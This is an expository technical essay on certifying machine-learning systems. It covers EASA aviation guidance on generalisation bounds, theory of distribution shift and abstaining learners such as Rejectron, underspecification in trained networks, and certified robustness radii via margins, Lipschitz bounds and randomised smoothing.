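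The rule of three assumes that the test queries are drawn independently from the same distribution as queries in deployment. The forecast assumes this too, and also that the pattern among the worst test queries continues beyond them. A failure that depends on a rare trigger phrase could break that pattern, because queries without the phrase give no sign of the failure. Such forecasts are useful for finding problems before release, but a low forecast is weaker evidence than a test with no failures that is as large as the deployment.

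### EASA's request for generalisation bounds

Aviation has long not relied on measuring software failure rates as low as one in a billion. Developers of flight software instead follow assurance processes, which range from level D for functions whose failure would have minor effects to level A for those whose failure could be catastrophic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these processes do not suit neural networks. The processes require engineers to trace each part of the code to a written requirement, which is impossible for individual weights. They also require tests that exercise all of the code, but a single input exercises every unit of a network to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% coverage.

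The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began looking for a replacement with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing autonomous flight software. Their 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, examined a visual landing system, and EASA described it at the time as a first major step towards "learning assurance". Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, from requirements down to code and back up through verification. The report added steps for managing data, training the model and checking what it has learned, which turn the V into a W. It also examined how to guarantee performance on unseen data, and how such guarantees could be used in a safety assessment alongside runtime monitoring and filtering.

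An error rate per image is different from a failure rate per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a network certified at 0.0003 errors per image could misread about 11 images in every hour of flight. Filtering matters because it can remove isolated errors by combining several images before the system acts. But consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so errors tend to come in runs, and multiplying the error rates of the individual images greatly underestimates the chance that several in a row are wrong.

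Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, gives non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." To explain the objective, EASA prints a version of the VC bound that omits some terms of Vapnik's formula.

The omission matters for overparameterised models. With 100,000 training examples and a VC dimension of 200,000, the printed formula bounds the gap at only about half a percentage point, because the logarithm multiplying the VC dimension is zero. For slightly larger VC dimensions, the formula requires the square root of a negative number. It makes sense only when the sample is larger than the VC dimension, a condition that EASA does not state. An applicant who applied it mechanically to a large network could therefore report a small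 but meaningless bound.

EASA does not expect applicants to rely on VC bounds for such networks, though. Citing the 2020 report, it notes that bounds for large models are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It mentions model compression as a way to get stronger bounds, and does not rule out that sharper ones will become usable. For now, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set in addition to the training data.

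Several other objectives concern the test set. For safety-related uses, it must share no data points with the training or validation data. EASA would also like it to consist of real data, with synthetic examples added where appropriate. If a poor test result leads the developer to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer be valid and may need to be replaced. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) likewise warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a follow-up to the 2020 report, that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers carefully control this reuse.

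Under Objective LM-14, the applicant should verify the bound from LM-04 on the test set. This check is useful if the bound was calculated from the training data. But if the bound came from the test set, checking it on the same examples provides no new evidence, and the applicant would need a second test set.

### What happened when engineers tried the bounds

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting objectives such as LM-04. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried several bounds, first on small models and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, published in May 2024, the bounds on the gap were precise for moderately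 sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The network's architecture also affected the bounds differently, so a conclusion drawn from one bound did not carry over to the others.

The consortium considers even a small bound insufficient, because the bounds rest on assumptions about data quality. It recommends adding statistical hypothesis tests, simulations of different scenarios, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. These additions are sensible, but most of them also depend on representative data.

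In the damage-detection task, a certified average accuracy may not be enough to establish safety. The target was 95% accuracy, and 59 independent test images without an error would be enough to certify it. But the MLEAP Consortium also asks how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed. If the network misses small dents at random, an inspector may catch them at the next check. If it always misses one type of lightning damage, repeated inspections with the same network will not find it.

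Drone collision avoidance was unusual because the network's job was to reproduce a large lookup table that engineers had already calculated. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid design for such tables, called Safety Net, which saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data are correct. When developers can list every input, they can compare every answer with the table and don't need a sampling argument. They can't do this for networks that process camera or microphone data, because they can't list every possible image or sound.

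### From guidance to rules

LM-04 has not yet become law. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA does not mention generalisation bounds in its summary, and the final wording is not yet settled. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA had also yet to publish a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June it had issued a new concept paper that extended its work to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

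Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA already applies the objectives in individual certification projects through special conditions. They interpret LM-04 as typically requiring a mix of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, such as complexity measures. They also report that EASA will at first accept only machine-learning components that contain no items at assurance levels A or B.

An international industry standard has the same restriction. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has worked since 2019 on the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first release covers only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for the higher levels, A and B. Levels C and D are for less severe failures, so testing comes closer to the failure rates they require. In August 2025 SAE International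 and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development that month.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has criticised the draft for focusing on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to define requirements for the deployed model's expected error, statistical confidence level, sensitivity to input changes and data completeness. A test-set bound directly addresses the first two requirements. The FAA has started with low-risk cases, and has agreed a method of compliance with Collins Aerospace for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation.

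### What the operating domain has to guarantee

A test-set bound covers only inputs from the distribution that produced the test set. Under EASA's guidance, developers specify the conditions of use before they collect data, with the aim of making the data match those conditions. They first describe the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work, and from it derive an operational design domain for the machine-learning component. Werner and colleagues explain that the second description must be more detailed and include both the ranges and the distributions of the operating parameters. For a landing camera, these parameters might include visibility, the height of the sun and the distance to the runway. Developers use the description to decide what data to collect, check whether the data represent the intended use, and define how the component should respond to inputs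 from outside the domain.

Ranges alone cannot support the bound, because they specify which inputs may occur but not how often. Suppose a landing system makes no errors on 10,000 independent test images, of which 100 show fog. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.03% for that mixture but about 3% for fog alone. At an airport where 20% of landings are in fog, combining separate limits for fog and clear weather gives an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or 25 times the original figure. Testing each condition separately avoids this problem, but only works for a short list of conditions, since ten parameters with five ranges each have almost ten million combinations.

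Checking that a data set is representative is also difficult. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence how complete and representative a data set is, and tested several methods of assessing these qualities. None could isolate even a subset of the factors, and all needed an expert to interpret the results. The methods gave useful results for tables and images but not for speech. An engineer can therefore present evidence for the i.i.d. assumption but can't prove it from the data.

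Monitoring the network's inputs in use adds a further safeguard. Cima and colleagues say that performance can be guaranteed only if inputs come from the distribution identified during development, and they recommend detecting inputs that do not. When the monitor finds one, the system can ignore the network or hand control to the pilot. But the monitor can miss some of these inputs. If they arrive once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor catches 99% of them, one gets through every 100,000 hours on average, and the test-set bound does not apply to it. The 99% figure is itself hard to establish, because engineers can test the monitor only on unfamiliar inputs they have collected or imagined.

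Recorded flights can eventually provide more evidence than any test programme, and EASA expects developers to record data for continuous safety assessment. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates three million hours annually. If the system never fails, one year of flights certifies a rate of at most one failure in a million hours, but passengers are exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates. Certifying one in a billion would take 1,000 years. Both figures assume that someone would notice every failure and that the model stays the same throughout. EASA's 2024 guidance rules out models that continue to learn in service, but developers may still replace a model with a retrained one, and the count of failure-free hours then restarts from zero.

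## What is left of a bound when deployment data differ from training data?

VC, margin and description-length bounds, like test-set bounds, apply only to inputs from the distribution the data came from. An example with two training points shows what can go wrong when inputs come from a different distribution.

### Two rules that fit equally well

A training set has two points, (1, 1) labelled plus and (−1, −1) labelled minus. The rules "plus if the first coordinate is positive" and "plus if the second coordinate is positive" both fit the data, each with a geometric margin of 1. A support vector machine classifies by the sign of the sum of the coordinates, because that boundary has a larger margin, √2. At (1, −1) the first rule gives plus, the second gives minus, and the machine's score is zero. Near that point, the machine's output is the sign of whichever coordinate has the larger absolute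 value, so it gives plus at (1, −0.9) and minus at (0.9, −1).

Swapping the coordinates leaves the training data unchanged but turns each rule into the other. Any capacity or margin calculated from the sample is therefore the same for both rules, so we can't use it to determine which is right at (1, −1). A description-length bound could be tighter for one rule, but only if the code the analyst fixed before seeing the data happened to give that rule a shorter string.

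More data from the training distribution don't help. If the two coordinates always agree in training but always disagree in deployment, an i.i.d. bound certifies both rules, even though one of them is wrong on every deployment input.

### A bound with two extra terms

Theorists call the training distribution the source and the distribution met in use the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result that links them. For every classifier f in a class,

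target error of f ≤ source error of f + D + λ.

D is half of a class-dependent distance between the source and target input distributions. Two classifiers in the class may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and D is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

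To prove the bound, let g be that best classifier. The target error of f is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which f and g disagree on target inputs. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on source inputs. f and g can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

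An i.i.d. bound is still useful here because it limits the first term, the source error. If the source error is at most 2%, D is 5% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 10%. In the two-point example, suppose the first coordinate is the true rule and we deploy the second. The source error and λ are both zero, but D is 1 because the two rules agree on all the training data and disagree on all the deployment data. The bound therefore allows a target error of 100%, and the deployed rule is in fact wrong on every target input.

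We can estimate D from unlabelled inputs. With m inputs from each distribution, the theorem adds 4√((2h ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) to the estimate, where h is the VC dimension. For a linear classifier that takes 100 measurements as input, the added term is about 0.63 at m = 100,000 and 0.07 at m = 10 million.

The estimate of D is useless for a class that can fit any labelling of the inputs, because some pair of classifiers in the class will agree on every source input in the sample and disagree on every target input. The estimated D is then 1 even if the two distributions are identical. The image networks that memorised random labels come close to being able to fit any labelling. If we split their training images at random into a source half and a target half, such a network could probably learn to tell the halves apart.

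This kind of distance is also hard to compute. Ben-David and colleagues showed that estimating it amounts to training a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. The better the best such classifier does, the larger the distance. Finding the best one is intractable for most reasonable classes, so in practice people train an ordinary classifier instead. If it does worse than the best possible one, the estimate of D is too low, which makes a safety claim look stronger than it should.

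λ can't be estimated from unlabelled inputs at all. Suppose the target inputs look exactly like the source inputs but all the labels are reversed. A classifier that is perfect on the source has a source error of zero and D is zero, but it gets every target input wrong. Only λ, which is 1, accounts for this. Estimating λ requires labelled target examples, and anyone who has those can bound the target error directly with Hoeffding's inequality.

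### When no learner can succeed

A better algorithm can't remove the need for such assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that see labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They considered the assumptions that the two input distributions are close, that one classifier in the class does well on both, and that the same rule labels source and target inputs (covariate shift). They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the other two don't guarantee success.

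The two-point example shows why the first assumption is needed, since a single rule in the class labels all the inputs correctly. A long row of closely spaced points shows why the second is needed. The source inputs are the even-numbered points, all positive, and the target inputs are the odd-numbered points, all negative. The rule "even means positive" labels every point correctly, but threshold classifiers can hardly distinguish the two sets, so D is close to zero. A learner that always answers "positive" makes no errors on the source and is always wrong on the target.

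Unlabelled target inputs can still help when the assumptions are strong enough. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings in which the number of labelled source examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, if the learner also has many unlabelled target inputs. But even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit with the number of possible inputs.

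A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. This doesn't help in the two-point example, because there are no training examples near (1, −1). Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that reweighting can also increase λ by an arbitrary amount without detection, because λ is unobservable.

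Stavropoulos leaves the weights unchanged and removes a different term, the source error. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on 10% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. Then λ, the sum of these errors, is 20%, and the standard bound for a classifier with the lowest possible source error is 30% plus the distance term. Stavropoulos trains a predictor so that, for every classifier g in the class, the predictor disagrees with g on the target inputs no more often than g errs on the source, apart from a small ε. If g is the best joint classifier, the predictor's target error is at most g's source error plus g's target error plus ε, which is λ + ε. In general, the distance between the distributions limits how small ε can be, so the bound becomes 20% plus the distance term.

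A learner can check this disagreement condition without target labels. The condition correctly fails in the two-point example. Both rules have zero source error, so the predictor would have to agree with both at (1, −1), where they give opposite labels. The best it can do is toss a coin and disagree with each rule half the time.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

Real training methods also have to return one of several rules that fit equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a method underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

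One of their simplest examples is an epidemic model in which β is the transmission rate and D (here a number of days, not the distance above) is how long people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 a day, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

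For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. They tested both on corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

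| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ordinary test set has 50,000 images, so Hoeffding's inequality would certify each copy's error to within about half a percentage point. Those certificates would be almost identical, although the copies' error varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Results on ordinary images also didn't help predict which copies would perform best on corrupted ones.

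Averages don't show all of the difference between results on ImageNet and ObjectNet. On the object classes that the two datasets share, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 24.5% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For two copies of BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25%.

Most of the lost accuracy came from the shift itself, though, rather than from the random seed. Pixelation lowered every ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by more than 50 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. BiT, the larger network, did much better on the altered images, and D'Amour and colleagues cite other studies in which scaling up models and data improved robustness roughly in step with ordinary accuracy. But BiT's results on low-contrast images show that the ambiguity remained.

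"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports similar effects in language and medicine. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between the models' gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for skin conditions, where chance could explain the variation between models for most skin types.

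They also linked underspecification to overparameterisation in a model they could analyse exactly, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the second layer and picks the smallest weights that fit the data. When such networks are very large, two random choices of first-layer weights give the same error on the training distribution. But someone who knows one network's weights can find a small constant shift that, when added to every input, triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's. No i.i.d. bound can be used to identify which shift a given network is vulnerable to.

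D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading feature does help on the training distribution. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. In that case, the most accurate classifier on the training distribution is the wrong one to deploy, and a tighter i.i.d. bound would give that classifier a stronger guarantee.

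### A learner that may refuse to answer

Learners can do better if they are allowed to abstain. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved the first such guarantees for any class of finite VC dimension and any two input distributions. Their learner sees labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which it will answer. They call this PQ learning, after the two distributions, P and Q.

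The learner needs both the option to refuse inputs and access to the test inputs before it decides which to refuse. If every training input is the same, a learner that must answer everywhere can only guess on the rest. If the learner must decide what to refuse before seeing any test inputs, an adversary can look for one accepted input that it gets wrong and submit that input repeatedly. A learner that can see the test inputs can notice that an unusual number of them fall in one small region.

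The Rejectron algorithm first fits a classifier f to the training data. It then searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with f on every training example but disagrees with f on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

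This works because the true rule is a possible rival, as long as it belongs to the class. When the search ends, the true rule disagrees with f on at most a share ε of the test inputs that the learner still answers. The learner also never refuses a training example so, by a VC argument, it will rarely refuse a new input from the training distribution. In the two-point example, if many test inputs have coordinates of opposite sign, the search finds the other rule and the learner refuses all such inputs.

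With n training examples, n test inputs and probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of wrong answers on the test distribution is at most 2ε and the rate of refusals on the training distribution is at most ε, where

ε = √(8h ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For a linear classifier with 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Training examples, and as many test inputs | Wrong answers | Refusals of ordinary inputs |
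|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 31% |
| 1 million | 22% | 11% |
| 10 million | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 million | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Without a shift, a VC bound limits the error of a linear classifier that fits 100,000 examples to about 3.5%. The gap between this bound and the one under shift is partly unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, the combined rate of errors and refusals under shift cannot shrink faster than √(h/n), whereas the usual rate for a perfect fit without shift is about h/n.

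The theorem limits the refusal rate only on the training distribution. On the test distribution, the rate can be higher by as much as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any set of inputs. If the distributions don't overlap, the learner may refuse every input, which is safe only if someone or something else can take over.

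The guarantee holds even when an adversary who knows the classifier chooses test inputs unlike the training inputs, as long as the labelling rule stays the same. Label noise weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time on both the training and test distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and its refusal rate will both stay below about 3.5%.

URejectron, a variant of Rejectron, ignores labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and refuses the inputs on which they disagree. This resembles out-of-distribution detection, in which a monitor flags unfamiliar inputs. URejectron's error guarantee is almost the same as Rejectron's, but the search is harder and may lead to needless refusals. URejectron learns to detect only differences that could affect some classifier in the class, and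 it needs a sample of the unfamiliar inputs to do so.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of URejectron, which trains a classifier to tell training images from test images, on handwritten letters. The training set contained eight lower-case letters, and half of each test set consisted of the same kinds of letters. The other half was capitals in the first test. In the second, adversarial test, it was one misclassified image of each letter, repeated 3,000 times with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that doesn't use test inputs, had an error rate below 1% on the inputs it accepted in the first test, but 77% in the second. The simplified URejectron made few errors and refused few inputs in both tests.

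### Certify the result or raise an alarm

Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier in a class that makes the fewest errors on a given set of examples, which is computationally hard even for very simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that a computer can obtain in reasonable time. Their learner may reject the test distribution as a whole, and it must meet two conditions, each with high probability: if it accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the test distribution, and if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

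The second condition stops the learner from always raising the alarm. A general test of whether two distributions are close is impractical, because even in simple cases the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of input measurements. The learner instead checks for differences that could affect the classifiers it is considering.

Its main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the measurements. In the two-point example, the product of the coordinates is 1 for both training points and −1 at (1, −1), so the shift changes its average. In general, the learner compares the averages of all products of up to k measurements and rejects if any of them differs too much. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and classifies by the polynomial's sign.

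The method works for classifiers that lie between two polynomials of degree k at every possible input. The two polynomials must also be close together on average over the training distribution. The squared gap between them is itself a polynomial, so if enough moments of the training and test inputs match, the gap is also small on average over the test inputs. The polynomials bound the classifier at every input, so the method needs no assumption about the test distribution.

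It does need to know a lot about the training distribution. With d measurements per input, the running times are roughly as follows:

| Classifiers | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the boundary through the origin | Log-concave, which includes Gaussian | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any linear, without label noise | Gaussian | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Any linear, with label noise | Gaussian, or uniform on ±1 | d to a power of order 1/ε² |
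| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform on ±1 | d to a power of order log(s/ε) |

With label noise, the guarantee becomes ε plus a multiple of λ, and Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that no learner can avoid a term of order λ. They also found classes for which certifying the result is much harder than ordinary learning. For convex regions under a Gaussian distribution, certification takes time exponential in d, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √d.

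These running times quickly become unmanageable. Inputs with 100 measurements have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and about 47 trillion up to degree 10. A small MNIST image has 784 pixels and 16 billion moments up to degree 4.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting a whole test distribution and refusing single inputs are computationally equivalent if both have to work for every training distribution. The first looks much cruder, but a learner that rejects a test distribution has in effect told it apart from the training distribution. Their method turns this into a weak test for a single input, strengthens that test by repetition, and divides the inputs into regions where the learner either answers or refuses.

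The equivalence also means that an efficient method that worked for every training distribution would solve what Klivans, Patel and colleagues call a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even if the method handled only linear classifiers with a margin. A margin can make the number of examples needed independent of the dimension, but it doesn't remove this obstacle. A learner that only receives examples therefore probably needs assumptions about the training distribution.

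They avoid the obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses, before it sees the test inputs. In the two-point example, one label at (1, −1) would show which of the two rules is correct. For linear classifiers, the learner uses these labels to find weights close to the true ones. Suppose inputs and weights have length 1 and the estimated weights are within γ/3 of the true weights. The estimated and true scores then differ by at most γ/3, so any input whose estimated score is at least 2γ/3 in absolute value gets the right label, whatever distribution it came from. A margin can certify individual answers under a shift here, but only because the learner knows the true rule almost exactly. The method also requires someone who can correctly label artificial inputs.

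More classes are now tractable when the training distribution is known. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster methods for refusing individual inputs. One runs in time polynomial in d for rules that combine a constant number of linear classifiers, a case no earlier method of this kind handled. The methods require the two sandwiching polynomials to be close only on average, which is a weaker condition than closeness in mean square.

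The guarantee is still very sensitive to label noise. If the learner may refuse a share η of ordinary inputs, the bound on wrong answers includes the training errors of the best classifier overall and the best joint classifier, added together and divided by η. If η is 5% and the same classifier is best in both senses, with a training error of 1%, this term alone is 40%.

False alarms are another practical problem. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) notes that the original version of testable learning, which assumes no shift but checks its assumptions about the inputs, may reject because of small deviations. The basic definition for shifted data has the same weakness, since it guarantees acceptance only if the training and deployment input distributions are identical. The filtering method of Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues also yields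 a tolerant version that must accept when the distributions are close.

Stavropoulos proved a new lower bound on the time needed to meet his disagreement condition within ε. For linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs, a large family of algorithms that includes gradient descent needs time at least d to a power of order 1/ε. He also showed that the number of examples required depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures its ability to match random signs and also appears in margin bounds.

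For other problems, researchers have begun to build algorithms that check their own assumptions. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes such algorithms as "self-certifying". This property matters more to a safety case than a small error bound, because engineers can respond to a violation of the i.i.d. assumption only if something alerts them to it.

### Why deep networks are still out of reach

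*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient methods for neural networks under shift, for networks that predict a number instead of a class. The methods assume that the training inputs are bounded or rarely extreme, the weights are bounded, and the training and test labels are limited in size. They make no assumption about the test inputs. For a network with one hidden layer of smooth, S-shaped units and suitable bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial in all the relevant quantities.

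The running time grows very quickly for deeper networks of a general kind. With k units in the first hidden layer, depth t and bounded inputs, it includes a factor of 2 to a power of order k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε. For ten units, a depth of three and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 1,265 if we ignore constants and logarithms, so the factor has about 380 digits. Image networks from a decade ago had hundreds of units per layer, which would make the factor much larger.

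The method produces its own predictor, by a form of polynomial regression with kernels, and guarantees that this predictor does nearly as well as the networks in the class, up to the usual λ term. It doesn't certify an already trained network, so a developer would have to deploy the method's predictor instead.

With an overparameterised network whose class can fit any labelling, Rejectron would refuse all new inputs, even without a shift. Such a class always contains another classifier that agrees with the trained network on every training example and disagrees with it on every new test input.

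Compression reduces this problem but doesn't yet solve it. Zhu and colleagues compressed student language models to about a kilobyte, which gives a class with a VC dimension of at most 9,331. Rejectron's theorem is for two-way classification, but applying its formula anyway to this figure and their 456,285 mathematics questions gives an ε of about 1.5, which is vacuous. Reducing refusals to 5% and wrong answers to 10% would take about 630 million labelled questions and as many unlabelled ones from the new source. The theorem would also require some student in the class to answer every question correctly.

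## Does a margin protect against the worst input near a known one?

Some attackers make only small changes to an ordinary input, such as a photograph or an email. A margin can give a guarantee against them without the i.i.d. assumption if it is measured as the distance from the new input to the decision boundary, because no change smaller than that distance can alter the model's answer. The training bounds use a different margin, measured on the training points, to limit the average error on new examples.

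For a linear classifier, this distance is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1), the score is 7 and the length of w is 5, so the distance is 1.4. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.16, −0.12). Any change to x shorter than 1.4 provably leaves the classifier's answer the same, so x has a certified radius of 1.4. The calculation uses no training data, so the result holds even if an adversary picks both the input and the change.

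Whether a distance of 1.4 is large depends on the number of measurements, because small changes to many measurements add up. For example, changing each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 5% of the full brightness range moves the image by 1.4.

### Support vector machines as robust classifiers

Training a support vector machine already provides some protection against changes to the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagined an adversary who may move every training input xᵢ by some δᵢ, as long as the lengths of all the moves add up to at most c. The loss of an example is the amount by which it misses the required score, max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)). They proved that, if no hyperplane separates the training data, minimising the total loss after the adversary's worst moves is the same as minimising

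c‖w‖ + total loss on the original data.

This is the soft-margin machine, apart from using ‖w‖ instead of ‖w‖², which only changes the setting of the trade-off constant.

Moving an input by δ changes its score by at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so the adversary can add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss. Since the data are not separable, the classifier gets at least one example wrong. The adversary can use the whole budget to move that example further onto the wrong side, which adds exactly c‖w‖.

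The adversary's budget c is shared across the whole training set, so the protection is weaker than it sounds. With 10,000 examples and c = 1, the adversary can move one example by 1, or all of them by 0.0001 each. Protecting against a move of 1 in every example could require a penalty up to 10,000 times larger.

The equivalence also concerns training inputs, and a new input can still lie right next to the boundary. Xu and colleagues extended the idea to new data by treating a test sample as a perturbed copy of the training sample. As both samples grow, almost every test example lies within any chosen distance of a training example with the same label. They used this to prove that support vector machines are consistent, without using the VC dimension. But the proof divides the input space into small cells, more than 10^1,100 of them for MNIST images and a distance of 1. The result helps explain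 why regularised machines tolerate noise, but it gives no certified radius for a new input.

We can calculate that radius from the new input's own distance to the boundary, even when the classifier uses a kernel. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, moving an input by r moves its feature vector by at most r/σ, so if the feature vector is at distance t from the hyperplane, the certified radius is at least σt.

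### Certified radii for networks

A network's decision boundary is curved, and its distance from an input is hard to compute. Even deciding whether any change within a given distance flips a ReLU network's answer is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a cheaper approach that gives a lower limit on the distance. It uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most that its list of scores can move per unit of movement in the input:

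certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L).

The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. For a linear classifier with a single score, L is ‖w‖ and the √2 is unnecessary, which gives the earlier formula.

A large score gap gives a large certified radius only if the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is small. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a score gap of 10.2. The gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so L must be at least 100. A network designed to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

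We can bound the network's Lipschitz constant L by the product of its layers' spectral norms, the same product that inflates the margin bounds for deep networks. With ten layers of spectral norm 2, a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.007. Designers therefore build every layer with a spectral norm of at most 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, and then train the network to widen its score gaps. This method does not work for standard transformers, because their attention layers multiply the input by itself and have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

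Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every measurement, and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under the noise, then

certified radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If we know only p_A, we can replace p_B by 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For the linear classifier above and σ = 1, noisy copies of (1, 1) get the original answer with probability 0.919. Since Φ⁻¹(0.919) = 1.4, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, though it may give a smaller value when the boundary is curved.

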